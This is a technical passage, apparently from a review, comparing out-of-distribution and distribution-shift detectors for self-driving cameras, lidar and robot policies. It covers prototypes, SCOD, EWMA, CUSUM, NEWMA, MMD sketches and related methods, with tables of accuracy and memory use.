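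A program picks a random training image as the first prototype and removes every image within a distance d of it. It repeats this with the remaining images until none are left. Every training image is then within d of some prototype. Engineers choose d, and the number of prototypes depends on it. If all the images were more than d apart, the program would keep every one.

A randomly chosen prototype may lie at the edge of its group. To improve the choice, the program adds up the distances from all training images to their nearest prototypes, then tries swapping one prototype for another training image and keeps the swap if the total falls. With 2,000 images and 141 prototypes, there are about 262,000 possible swaps, and checking them all would require computing about 74 billion distances. The program instead tries a fixed number of swaps, starts again from a new random cover several times,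 and keeps the set with the lowest total. Because the program checks only the total, it can accept a swap that leaves a rare scene more than d from the nearest prototype.

The score of a new frame is its distance to the nearest prototype. To speed up the search, the car also stores a table of the distances between prototypes, which lets the detector skip some comparisons. If the frame is 0.1 from prototype A, and A is 0.5 from prototype B, the frame must be at least 0.4 from B, so the detector can skip B because A is closer.

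The detector ranks each score among 1,000 calibration scores to get a p-value, then combines the p-values of six successive frames. When it raises an alarm, it can mark the pixels that differ most from the nearest prototype. In the braking experiment, it highlighted the rider of the bicycle that caused a crash, so a developer could see what was missing from the training data. An autoencoder doesn't provide a training example to compare the input with.

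### How prototypes compare with autoencoders

In the rain experiment, a distance limit of 0.2 reduced about 2,000 training images to 141 prototypes. Selecting the prototypes took about 10 minutes, while training each autoencoder took about three hours. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), given here in percent, is the chance that an abnormal example gets a higher score than a normal one, and guessing gives 50.

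| Detector in heavy rain | AUROC | False alarms | Missed | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 prototypes | 97.2 | 0 of 26 drives | 0 of 74 | 19 ms |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 89.1 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 74 | 56 ms |
| β-VAE, latent divergence | 48.0 | 0 of 26 | 74 of 74 | 107 ms |

Only the prototype detector processes frames as fast as the camera produces them. Its average detection delay was zero frames, but this understates the real delay. The training images had rain levels from 0 to 10 and the changepoint was set at 20, so the rain was already outside the training range before the delay count began. The test also included only 26 normal drives. Even with no false alarms in those drives, the true rate could be as high as 11% per drive at 95% confidence, or about 65 false alarms an hour for six-second drives.

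With the same settings, the prototype detector also detected fog, nightfall, snow and the bicycle in all 27 drives for each change. It detected fog after 0.07 frames on average, compared with 6.4 for the reconstruction error. It was slower in snow, taking 6 frames compared with 1.3, because it waits until its six-frame window is full.

The β-VAE's scores separated snow from normal weather almost perfectly (AUROC 99.2), but it missed all 27 snowy drives because its alarm threshold was set wrong. In fog its AUROC was 29, worse than guessing, so it tended to score foggy images as more normal than clear ones, possibly because fog hides detail and an image with little detail can produce a typical latent code.

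Yang and colleagues needed even fewer prototypes to detect the painted-line attacks. With either 69 or 26 prototypes, their method detected every attack and gave warning about 60 frames before a crash, compared with 21 frames for the plain VAE and 69 frames for the β-VAE.

The lidar results are much weaker. In these tests, a neural network steered a small racing car around an L-shaped track. The network had learned in a simulator where every laser beam returned correctly. On the real track, shiny walls deflected some beams, so the car detected open space where there was a wall. The detector had to raise an alarm before a crash, and the car crashed in 55 of the 236 real test runs.

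| Detector on lidar scans | Crashes predicted | Alarms on runs without a crash, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 24 prototypes, 20-scan window | 75% | 18% |
| 41 prototypes, 10-scan window | 86% | 36% |
| 24 prototypes, 10-scan window | 91% | 41% |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 86% | 77% |
| β-VAE, latent divergence | 98% | 76% |

Since 181 of the 236 runs had no crash, a detector that raised an alarm on every run would also be wrong 77% of the time. The autoencoders therefore provided almost no information about crashes. The prototypes provided some, but their most selective setting predicted only three quarters of the crashes, about 14 scans ahead on average. The task is difficult because all real scans differ somewhat from simulated ones, and because a deflected beam leads to a crash only if it affects the steering at a critical moment.

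### A sketch of the network's curvature

A distance between feature vectors doesn't account for how the network uses those features. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) presents SCOD, a method that starts from the network's weights.

For any input, the gradient g lists how sensitive the network's output is to a small change in each weight. Training fixes the combinations of weights that affect the outputs on the training images. Other combinations could take many values without worsening the network's fit to the training data. If the output for a new image depends on these other combinations, the training data provide little support for that output.

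SCOD finds the k directions u₁ to uₖ in which the training gradients are strongest, and a number λ for the strength of each. For a network with one output and M training images, and with the method's one free scale setting at its default of 1, the score is

‖g‖² − Σⱼ [λⱼ / (λⱼ + 1/(2M))] (uⱼ · g)²

The first term is the total sensitivity to the weights, and the sum subtracts the part that the training data have constrained. Keeping fewer directions subtracts less, so the shortened calculation always overestimates the score.

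Finding these directions is difficult. *TaxiNet*, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing-mounted camera, has 11.2 million weights, and the matrix that relates every pair of them would take up 500 TB. SCOD multiplies this matrix by random matrices to produce a much smaller sketch, which a program can use to recover the strongest directions approximately. The matrix is a sum of contributions from individual images, and so is the sketch, so the program can add each image's contribution and then discard the image. Processing 30,000 images took one pass and less than half an hour, with a working sketch of about 2 GB. Sharma and colleagues kept seven directions for TaxiNet.

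TaxiNet was trained on simulated images from clear mornings and tested under clouds, in the afternoon and in the evening. SCOD had an AUROC of 99.5 and took 18 ms per image. Restricting it to the last 15% of the network's layers, with 20 directions, raised the AUROC to 100.0 and cut the time to 7 ms. An ensemble of five separately trained networks, which uses their disagreement as the score, also reached 100.0 but took 31 ms.

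SCOD also worked better on small photographs of animals and vehicles when it analysed only the last layers. When Sharma and colleagues applied it to the full network, it did worse than the uncertainty in the network's own output. Early layers detect edges and textures that appear in almost all images, so their gradients are little help in telling whether an image is familiar.

If SCOD covers only a final linear layer with one output, the gradient is the feature vector with a constant 1 appended for the layer's offset. If SCOD also keeps all directions, its score ranks images almost exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Including earlier layers adds information about how the network computes those features.

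Sharma and colleagues also tested whether high scores correspond to large errors. They took images from a whole clear day, which differ only slightly from the morning training images, and split them into two groups by the size of TaxiNet's error. SCOD's scores separated the groups almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence than detecting clouds, since a safety engineer wants to know when the network's error is large, but it comes from one network in one flight simulator.

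### Memory and access to the training data

The next table compares the references for the braking camera. The autoencoder figure is an estimate based on the layer sizes that Cai and Koutsoukos report, and it excludes layers whose size depends on the image resolution. The SCOD figure assumes a braking network the same size as TaxiNet, whose underlying design also produces feature vectors of 512 numbers.

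| Reference | Size |
|---|---|
| 64 cluster centres | 0.13 MB |
| 141 prototypes, as feature vectors | 0.29 MB |
| Mean and covariance | 0.53 MB |
| Variational autoencoder | at least 28 MB |
| SCOD, seven directions through the full network | 313 MB |
| 141 prototypes, as raw images | 325 MB |

Each SCOD direction has as many numbers as the network has weights, so seven directions take seven times the network's memory. Applying SCOD to only the last layers greatly reduces the memory required. Prototypes, too, take little memory only if the car stores them as feature vectors or shrunken images. SSIM requires pixels rather than feature vectors, and at the Lincoln's resolution the 141 images would fill a sizeable part of a small computer's memory.

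Storing the calibration scores takes little memory. The 2,040 scores in the first braking experiment take up 8 KB, and the 71,999 needed to test every frame with one false alarm an hour would take up 288 KB.

The references also differ in how many passes over the training data they require. A mean and covariance or a SCOD sketch needs one pass. K-means and prototype search use the same images many times, and Cai and Koutsoukos trained their VAE for 350 passes. Someone with access to the training data has to do this work before deployment. If a carmaker buys a finished braking network and the supplier keeps the training images, the supplier has to build the reference too. The carmaker could record its own normal drives, but the detector would compare new images with those drives, not with the network's training images.

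Engineers also need the old images after retraining the network, because retraining changes the features. If the weights stay the same, engineers can add new training data to a mean, a covariance or a sketch without using the old images.

### Results on current robots

Recent research on robot arms sets detectors a harder test, which is to warn that a task is about to fail. The robots follow learned policies, networks that turn camera images into movements. Researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, so guessing gives 50%.

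In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores on policies trained on human demonstrations. One score was the distance from PCA-reduced image features to the nearest of 64 cluster centres. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), this score came from earlier work in which the developers also had recordings of failures. Xu and colleagues gave it only successful runs.

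The simulation tests covered four tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, and in half of the tests the camera moved up by 10 centimetres during the run. Across 16 comparisons of accuracy, the score based on cluster centres was never the best and ranked among the top three in three. On real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills, it was best in one of 12 comparisons and in the top three in seven. The most consistent score came from a network that learns the density of normal observations. Taking the best score in each case, balanced accuracy averaged only about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots.

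In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which also receive a written instruction such as "place the carrot in the bowl". They compared older scores with their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, a small network trained on both successful and failed runs. In each table cell, the first number is the balanced accuracy in percent on tasks in the detector's training data, and the second is the balanced accuracy on new tasks.

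| Policy and setting | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Cluster centres | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 67 / 51 | 76 / 64 | 53 / 49 | 85 / 83 |
| π0, simulation | 79 / 63 | 58 / 62 | 59 / 46 | 89 / 89 |
| π0.5, simulation | 64 / 61 | 54 / 70 | 64 / 62 | 86 / 71 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 68 / 68 | 67 / 66 | 53 / 47 | 97 / 91 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 78 / 63 | 69 / 64 | 54 / 57 | 97 / 97 |

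Differences of a few points mean little on the real arm, where each group had only 40 test runs on new tasks. None of the three distance scores reached 80% anywhere, and the cluster centres often did no better than guessing. The thresholds were also far too loose for use in a car, since Park and colleagues averaged the results over intended false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25% per run.

The nearest-neighbour score is not compact either, because it stores the features from every step of every training run. This design follows *SAFE* (2025), an earlier study of failure detection. Despite the extra memory, the score had no consistent advantage over the Mahalanobis distance.

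Much of the gap arises because a distance score measures whether an input is unfamiliar, while these tests evaluate how well the detectors predict failure. A robot can fail in familiar conditions, for example by dropping a carrot in a kitchen it was trained in. On new tasks, successful runs are also far from the reference, which makes them harder to distinguish from failures by distance.

Park and colleagues added examples of failure to the distance scores by taking the distance to the successful runs minus the distance to the failed ones. This did not solve the problem, because most steps in a failed run are normal until something goes wrong, so the reference for failure consisted largely of ordinary movements. When they relabelled the steps before each mistake as normal, the two groups separated much more clearly. Their detector learns to find the steps that indicate failure without such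 labels, but it needs recordings of failures, which are expensive to collect and, for a braking function, dangerous.

Xu and colleagues found a related problem with thresholds set under normal conditions. When they crumpled the towel or replaced it with one of a new colour, some detectors flagged almost every run, including successful ones. The robot often moved slowly or jerkily in these successful runs, so the alarms had some basis. Setting new thresholds from successful runs under the changed conditions helped, but engineers must anticipate the change and record those runs first.

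The Mahalanobis distance is still used partly because it is simple to set up. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tried two configurations of it, compared with 18 for cluster centres. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that this distance was the most stable of several tried, and sums it over a run instead of judging each step alone.

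*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this distance with a check on the robot's plans. The robot's policy plans several movements at a time and replans before finishing them, so successive plans overlap. If the plans disagree about the same moment, the policy may be about to fail even though the camera image looks familiar. The distance covers cases where the plans agree but the network's internal features are far from those of its training data. The combination needs neither recordings of failures nor a second network.

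## Running averages that compare new inputs with old ones

A detector that scores images one at a time cannot detect that a familiar kind of scene, such as dusk, has become more common. To find such a change, a detector has to compare many inputs as a group with the training data or with the camera's earlier images.

### Sliding windows

The most direct method keeps the latest B inputs in one window and the B inputs before them in another. It averages the feature vectors in each window and raises an alarm when the two averages are too far apart. When a new input arrives, the program adds it to the newer window, moves that window's oldest input to the older window, and deletes the older window's oldest input. Updating the averages takes the same time for any B, but the program has to subtract each input that leaves a window, so it must store all 2B inputs.

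For the braking camera, two 250-frame windows (12.5 seconds each) together take up 1 MB as feature vectors and 1.15 GB as raw images. Two one-hour windows take up 295 MB as feature vectors. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) combines several autoencoders, each with its own pair of windows, so memory use grows with the number of autoencoders. Ten autoencoders with windows of 250 feature vectors would need about 10 MB.

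Longer windows make a change easier to find but take longer to fill. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested this trade-off on aerial photographs in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained networks to classify scenes from one collection and then ran them on scenes from two others. ResNet-18, a small image network, correctly classified 98% of new images from the collection it was trained on, but only 84% from a collection called UC Merced. Eight detectors from two open-source libraries then compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 shifted images with a fixed reference set.

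With ResNet-18 features and UC Merced images, the detectors generally found more of the shifted windows as the windows grew, but their detection rates differed widely. The Cramér–von Mises test, which compares cumulative distributions, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. The Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, had a low rate with small windows and improved with larger ones. Computing time depended on both the method and the software. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, ran faster in one library than in the other.

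These computing times exclude the wait for a window to fill, which at 20 frames a second adds 0.8 seconds for 16 images and 3.2 seconds for 64. Scoring images one at a time avoids the wait and took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, but the six scores tested would have flagged 83 to 88% of normal images if set to catch 95% of shifted ones. The window results may look better than they are, because the detection rate counts only shifted windows and so is unaffected by false alarms on normal ones. Video is also harder, since 64 neighbouring frames contain much less information than 64 separate photographs.

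### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) needs no window. At each step, it moves a small fraction of the way towards the new input:

z_t = (1 − Λ) z_{t−1} + Λ x_t

Here x_t is the new feature vector, z_t is the average, and Λ is the forgetting rate, between 0 and 1. An input from k steps ago has weight Λ(1 − Λ)^k. With Λ = 0.01, an input's weight falls to 37% of its original value after 100 frames, or five seconds. The program can discard each frame immediately, and the average for the braking camera takes 2 KB at any forgetting rate.

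The detector compares this average with a normal value, such as the mean feature vector of the training data. To set the alarm limit, engineers need to know how much the average varies when nothing has changed. For a single score with standard deviation σ and independent inputs, the standard deviation of the average settles at

σ_z = σ √(Λ / (2 − Λ))

The detector raises an alarm when the average is more than L times σ_z above normal. A review, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), repeats an earlier suggestion of Λ = 0.2 for monitoring a classifier's error rate. The next table shows how many frames pass before the expected average crosses the limit with Λ = 0.2 and with a slower rate, using L = 3.

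| Rise in the score | Λ = 0.2 | Λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 2 frames | 8 frames |
| 0.3 standard deviations | never | 123 frames |

The fast average responds sooner to the large change, but its noise hides the small one. The slow average detects both, though it takes six seconds to detect the small change.

### The CUSUM recursion

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does not require engineers to choose how quickly old data should fade. It adds up how far each score s_t exceeds an offset ζ, and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

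W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + s_t − ζ)

Suppose that normal scores average 1, the offset is 1.5, the alarm threshold is 2, and the distribution changes at frame 5.

| Frame | Score | Score − 1.5 | Sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.1, alarm |

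The score of 1.9 at frame 3 does not cause an alarm, because the next score cancels it, but the same score at frame 8 causes one because it follows three other high scores.

At each frame, W is the largest total over any run of consecutive frames ending at the current one, or zero if all those totals are negative. The detector can therefore check every possible changepoint while storing only one number. W last rose above zero at frame 5, which is the best estimate of when the change began.

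This method saves memory only if the score and the offset are chosen in advance. The offset must lie between the average score before the change and the average after it. If fog raised the average only from 1 to 1.4, the sum in the example would keep returning to zero. A lower offset would let the sum grow after such a small change, but ordinary variation would also add more to it.

### NEWMA

An EWMA or a CUSUM needs to know what is normal. Engineers with the training data can supply this, but a carmaker that bought a finished network without its training images may not be able to. Keriven, Garreau and Poli (2018), in *NEWMA*, avoid the problem by keeping two averages of the same stream. One has a forgetting rate Λ, and the other has a smaller rate λ, so it changes more slowly:

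z_t = (1 − Λ) z_{t−1} + Λ x_t

z′_t = (1 − λ) z′_{t−1} + λ x_t

NEWMA raises an alarm when the distance between the two averages, ‖z_t − z′_t‖, reaches a threshold. The paper's first proposition explains why this works like a comparison of two windows. In the difference z_t − z′_t, an input from k steps ago has the weight

Λ(1 − Λ)^k − λ(1 − λ)^k

The newest input has k = 0, so its weight is Λ − λ, which is positive. The first term shrinks faster than the second as the input ages, and eventually the weight becomes negative. The number of recent inputs with positive weight is

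B = log(Λ/λ) / log((1 − λ)/(1 − Λ)), rounded up.

Within each average, all the weights add up to 1, including that of the starting value. In the difference, the positive and negative weights therefore cancel exactly. If C is the sum of the positive weights, then

C = (1 − λ)^B − (1 − Λ)^B

z_t − z′_t = C × (weighted average of the last B inputs − weighted average of everything earlier)

With Λ = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, B is 69 frames, about three and a half seconds, and C is 0.25. If a feature jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the difference between the averages is 0.15 after 20 frames, peaks at 0.25 after 69, and falls to 0.05 after 300. If fog lasts long enough, both averages reflect the fog and the difference disappears, so NEWMA has to raise its alarm while the change is fairly recent. The difference between an EWMA and the training mean, however, stays high for as long as the fog lasts.

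### From averages to whole distributions

The average of feature vectors can stay the same even when their distribution changes. Suppose a feature is always 0 before a change, and afterwards is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Its average is 0 both before and after. Averaging the feature's square would reveal this change, but other changes leave the average square the same.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions instead. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

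k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

It equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. If X and X′ are independent inputs from distribution P, and Y and Y′ are independent inputs from Q, then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

The first two terms measure the average similarity within each distribution, and the third measures the similarity between them. In the example with σ = 1, the three expectations are 1, 0.57 and 0.61, so the squared discrepancy is about 0.35. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical.

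A direct calculation compares inputs in pairs, so the program has to store them. Random Fourier features remove this need. Before deployment, a program draws m random vectors ω₁ to ω_m, called frequencies, whose entries follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/σ. It then converts each input into 2m numbers:

ψ(x) = (1/√m) × (cos(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω_m·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, sin(ω_m·x))

The dot product of ψ(x) and ψ(y) is the average of cos(ω_j·(x − y)) over the m frequencies, because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b). For the Gaussian kernel, the average over all possible frequencies is exactly k(x, y), so the average over m randomly chosen frequencies approximates it.

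Averages are enough because multiplication distributes over addition, so the product of two groups' average ψ equals the average product over all pairs between them. The squared distance between the two averages therefore expands into approximately the three terms of the MMD, and the program can compute it without forming any pairs. It can run NEWMA on ψ(x) instead of x and discard each frame as before.

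In the example, a frequency of 1 is enough to detect the change, because the average cosine falls from cos 0 = 1 to cos 1 ≈ 0.54.

The approximation error in the squared discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many frequencies. Keriven and colleagues set the width σ from the median distance between pairs of early inputs, which worked better in their tests than much larger or smaller values.

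### Counting the memory

With 500 frequencies, each average contains 1,000 numbers, so NEWMA's two averages take up 8 KB. The frequencies take up far more, because each is a vector of 512 numbers.

| What the braking camera stores | Size |
|---|---|
| Two averages of 1,000 cosines and sines | 8 KB |
| 500 random frequencies | 1.02 MB |
| Two windows of 250 feature vectors | 1.02 MB |
| Two windows of one hour of feature vectors | 295 MB |

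If the camera stores the frequencies, NEWMA takes as much memory as a plain sliding window of 250 frames. Over longer periods it takes less memory than the window, since its memory use does not depend on B. The frequencies never change, so they can be stored in cheap read-only memory, and every car of the same model can use the same set.

A program can avoid storing the frequencies by regenerating them for every frame from a short random seed. For this camera, that means producing 256,000 random numbers per frame, or 5.1 million a second. Another option is Fastfood, which replaces the frequency table with a structured approximation. Its memory use grows with the number of frequencies but not with the length of the feature vector, so 500 frequencies would take a few kilobytes. It also takes less computing time than an ordinary table, which requires 256,000 multiplications to convert one frame,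 about as many as the Mahalanobis distance.

Keriven and colleagues also used an optical processor, which performs the random multiplications by scattering a beam of light through a material and needs no stored table. LightOn, which employed one of the researchers, provided the processor. The hardware is impressive for very long feature vectors, but there is little need for it in a car with 512 features.

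### NEWMA in experiments

Keriven and colleagues first tested NEWMA on a million artificial inputs with 100 features each, drawn from a mixture of ten bell-shaped clusters that changed every 2,000 inputs. They compared NEWMA with a sliding window that used the same random features, and with Scan-B, which calculates the MMD between a recent window and several older ones. All three methods used B = 250.

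The sliding window performed poorly. NEWMA detected changes sooner than Scan-B but missed slightly more of them. In a second test, the methods had to detect the start of speech in louder background noise. NEWMA was again quicker, and this time Scan-B missed slightly more changes. Keriven and colleagues suspect that Scan-B's use of several older windows makes it sensitive to data as varied as audio. NEWMA's running time did not depend on B, while Scan-B's grew in proportion to it.

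Both tests used a self-adjusting threshold. The program keeps exponentially weighted averages of the squared distance and of the square of that value, and uses them to estimate a normal range. This worked better than any fixed threshold for all the methods. However, the suggested setting allows false alarms on 5% of inputs, which would be one per second for the braking camera.

### Choosing the forgetting rate

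With a smaller forgetting rate, the average covers more inputs, which reduces noise and makes smaller changes detectable but lengthens the detection delay. In NEWMA, the bound on the noise is proportional to √(Λ + λ). Keriven and colleagues suggest choosing B first, since it is a number of frames, which engineers can interpret more easily than a rate. Many pairs of rates give the same B, so a program searches for the pair with the least noise relative to C. In their tests, raising Λ above this choice while keeping B the same led to more missed changes and only slightly shorter delays.

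For B = 250, the search gives rates of about 0.008 and 0.0016. The paper recommends 1/(4(Λ + λ)²) frequencies, so that the approximation error is no larger than the noise. That is roughly 2,600 frequencies, or 5.3 MB. The recommended number grows with the square of B, so it soon becomes impractical for longer comparisons. NEWMA still works with fewer frequencies, but its distance then approximates the MMD less accurately.

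The theory behind these choices assumes independent inputs, but on the road, neighbouring frames are nearly identical and scenes change constantly. With B = 69, NEWMA would compare the last few seconds with the time before them, so it could raise an alarm when the car entered a tunnel or turned into a street with trees. Detecting a change in the weather or the camera requires a B long enough to cover many ordinary scenes, perhaps an hour of driving. The averages still take up 8 KB, but an abrupt fault may take many minutes to detect. For a B of a month, the rates are so small that four-byte numbers would round the updates away, so the averages would need eight-byte numbers.

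A system can run several pairs of averages at different rates. It calculates the cosines and sines only once per frame, so each further average adds just 4 KB of memory and a little arithmetic. The slowest pair will still miss a drift slow enough for both its averages to follow. Some methods need no fixed window length, but their summaries grow slowly with time.

OKAFF, the method in Jiang and Bodenham's *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026), adjusts its forgetting rate to the data. It keeps one weighted average of the cosines and sines, measures how far each new input is from that average, and shifts the rate slightly in the direction that would have made the distance smaller. In steady conditions, the rate stays close to its starting value of 0.001. After a change, the old data match the new inputs poorly, so the rate rises and the old data fade sooner. OKAFF also has to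 store how the sum used to compute the average changes with the rate. With 500 frequencies, this brings its summary to 8 KB, the same as NEWMA's.

OKAFF raises an alarm when the squared length of its average leaves a normal range. With a Gaussian kernel, this length depends on how spread out the inputs are, but not on where they are centred. If every input moves by the same amount, the length eventually returns to its earlier value, so OKAFF has to detect the change while its average still mixes old and new inputs. In simulations with 20 features, OKAFF and most of the other methods detected moderate and large shifts of this kind within about ten inputs. OKAFF's main advantage over the other methods was in detecting changes in spread. Increasing the number of frequencies from 500 to 5,000 hardly improved its results.

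The difference was far larger when the methods had only 50 inputs to settle before monitoring began. Jiang and Bodenham set each method's average run length to about 500 inputs. When all 20 features rose by one standard deviation, OKAFF detected the change after 9 inputs on average and succeeded in 95% of runs, while NEWMA took 764 inputs and succeeded in 58%. Since NEWMA's signal fades soon after a change, many of its late detections were probably false alarms.

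NEWMA's start-up is a likely cause. Its two averages begin at the same value and approach the normal average at different speeds, so the gap between them at first looks like a change. In this test B was 50, so the gap was largest after about 50 inputs, just as monitoring began. Keriven and colleagues designed NEWMA to be usable after 2B inputs, which would have been 100. The result is a good reason to give NEWMA a longer start-up, but it is weak evidence of how NEWMA would perform on a camera that runs for months.

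On 28 real data series in which people had marked the changes, OKAFF had an average F1 score of 0.78 and NEWMA had 0.69. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found, and 1 is perfect. Both scores are optimistic because they use the settings that turned out best for each series. OKAFF and NEWMA ran at similar speeds.

### Changes in how sensors depend on each other

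The averages so far ignore the order of the inputs. If someone shuffled a long recording, its average cosines and sines would stay the same. Some faults change only how one reading follows from another. Suppose two sensors give readings a and b, plus some random noise at every step:

- Before the change, the next a is 0.9 times the current a, and the next b is 0.9 times the current b.
- After the change, the next a is −0.9 times the current b, and the next b is 0.9 times the current a.

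In both cases, the readings have the same variance, and a and b are uncorrelated at any given moment. If the noise is Gaussian, a and b also have the same joint distribution at any given moment in both cases, so even an exactly computed MMD between single readings would be zero.

*CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) detects such changes by estimating the matrix that best predicts the next reading from the current one. It updates this matrix at every step, giving less weight to older readings, and then calculates the largest eigenvalues, which describe how quickly the readings decay and whether they oscillate. In the example, the eigenvalues change from 0.9 and 0.9 to +0.9i and −0.9i, which indicates oscillation.

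Software can return eigenvalues in a different order each time, so the program matches each one to the closest eigenvalue from the previous step. It then takes an exponentially weighted average of their movements. Normally, the movements have no consistent direction and largely cancel out. After a change, the eigenvalues move in the same direction for a while, and the program raises an alarm when the average movement becomes unusually large.

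CHASM's memory use stays fixed as new inputs arrive, but it grows with the square of the number of features. For 512 features, its two main tables would take up 2.1 MB. For 64 features, the most in the real-world tests, they take up 33 KB.

In simulations with two sensors and bell-shaped noise, CHASM scored an F1 of 0.75, and the closest of six competitors scored 0.74. When the noise contained more extreme values, CHASM scored 0.73 and the same competitor scored 0.62. On surveillance video, CHASM scored 0.62 and the next method 0.61, a small gap given the standard deviation of about 0.2 between videos. On movement data from accelerometers, CHASM came second with 0.35, while the top method scored 0.47. These figures come from the best settings for each method.

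The choice of forgetting rate has the same drawback here as in the simpler averages. Khamesi and colleagues show that at a rate of 0.01, the estimate depends on the equivalent of about 100 readings, so its error never disappears. Without forgetting, the estimate becomes steadily more accurate, but a long history outweighs any new data. No forgetting worked best in the simulations with more sensors, while some forgetting worked better on real data.

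### Running a CUSUM on prediction errors

Some components' estimates can be checked against the correct answer soon after they are made. A self-driving car that predicts where nearby vehicles will go can check its prediction a few seconds later. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor the errors in such predictions. Even in familiar traffic, the errors alternate between a low level and a high one, for instance when another car cuts in, so large errors are not unusual in themselves. Their detector, DC-MMD, therefore uses pairs of consecutive errors, which show both how large the errors are and how often the level switches.

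DC-MMD collects a block of 50 errors, calculates the MMD between their pairs and a reference from normal driving, and adds the result to a CUSUM. It then empties the block and starts again. This design is a compromise between a window and a running summary. It holds some recent data, but 50 numbers take only 200 bytes, and the computation per step does not grow with time.

The tests used recorded traffic from American highways and from city streets in Boston, Singapore and Beijing. To create a shift, Guo and Su moved the recorded paths by half a metre on average, which raised the prediction error by about 148%. DC-MMD's detection delay was 15 to 35% shorter than that of the strongest earlier sequential method at a similar rate of false alarms. When Guo and Su assumed no knowledge of the new distribution, DC-MMD's delay was 16.7 steps, almost the same as the 16.4 steps of a simpler CUSUM whose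 assumed minimum shift suited the data. DC-MMD is therefore most useful when engineers cannot estimate the size of the change well.

The relative improvement is easier to interpret than the absolute delays. A delay of 17 steps is hard to reconcile with a detector that checks only after every 50 errors, and the paper gives the corresponding time between false alarms as 1 or 2, without a unit. The offset is also questionable. Guo and Su intended the sum to drift downwards in normal conditions, but they set the offset to the average MMD of normal blocks, which makes the average step zero. Ordinary variation will therefore eventually carry the sum over the threshold. A slightly higher offset would fix this, but the detector would respond more slowly to a small shift.

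## Summaries whose memory grows only with the logarithm of time

A change in the braking camera's images may have begun a second ago or a month ago. No single window length suits both cases. A system can run several windows or pairs of averages at once, but engineers still have to choose their lengths in advance.

A full scan avoids this choice by testing every possible starting time. At each new frame, it splits the record at every earlier frame and compares the inputs before and after the split. A CUSUM also tests every starting time, but it can do so with one stored number only because engineers fix its score and offset beforehand. Without a known normal value, the detector needs the averages on both sides of every split, so it must keep a running sum for every past frame, or 631 million sums after a year.

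The split can be approximate. For a change that began 30 days ago, a split 25 days back works almost as well as the correct one, but for a change that began a second ago, the split has to be within a fraction of a second. A detector can therefore keep fine detail about the recent past and coarse detail about the distant past. If each split is twice as far back as the one before, about 30 splits cover a year of frames.

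### Merging blocks of equal size

The program puts each new input in its own block. A block stores only the sum and count of its inputs. Whenever the two newest blocks are the same size, the program merges them by adding their sums and counts. The table shows the block sizes for the first eight inputs, with the oldest block first.

| Input | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
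| 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 6 | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| 7 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| 8 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8 |

The block sizes correspond to the binary digits of the number of inputs. For example, seven is 111 in binary, so seven inputs form blocks of 4, 2 and 1. Doubling the length of the stream adds at most one block.

The detector compares the averages on either side of each boundary between blocks. With n₁ inputs before the boundary and n₂ after it, the score is

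√(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (distance between the two averages)

An average of few inputs is noisy, and the square root gives it less weight, so the same threshold can serve every boundary.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, 0 for the first four and 1 from the fifth onwards. When the eighth input arrives, the boundary after the fourth gives a score of √(4 × 4 / 8) × 1 = 1.41. The program then merges all eight inputs into one block and loses that boundary. At the ninth input, it can only compare the newest input with the average of the first eight, which is 0.5, so the score falls to 0.47. A full scan would still find the correct split and give a score of 1.49. This is a severe case because half of the merged block comes from after the change. With a long normal history, the changed inputs would be only a small part of the block.

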